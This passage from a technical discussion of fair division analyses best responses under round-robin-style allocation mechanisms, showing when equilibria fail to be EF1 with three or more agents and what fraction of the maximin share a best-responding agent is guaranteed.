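With three agents, an agent can have several best responses, some of which lead to an unfair allocation. Suppose agents 1 and 2 want neither of two goods and agent 3 wants both. Under the standard version, agent 1 gets the first good. If agent 3's report implies that she envies agent 1, agent 2 gets the second good. Otherwise, agent 1 gets both. Agent 3 gets nothing either way, so every report is a best response for her, including one that gives both goods to agent 1. With four or more agents, every version has equilibria in which the allocation is not even approximately EF1 for some agent.

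The maximin share guarantees hold for any number of agents because they depend only on the value of an agent's own bundle. An honest agent gets at least 1/n of her maximin share, since she considers the allocation EF1, and a best response gives her at least as much value as honesty would. Her envy also depends on how the remaining goods are divided among the others, which she does not consider when choosing her report.

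In the best-item and preferred-item versions, a best-responding agent gets more than half of her maximin share, while the truthful lottery for three agents guarantees 1/3 of it. But she needs to know the other agents' reports to find a best response, and Tao and Yang point out that finding one is computationally intractable even for round-robin.
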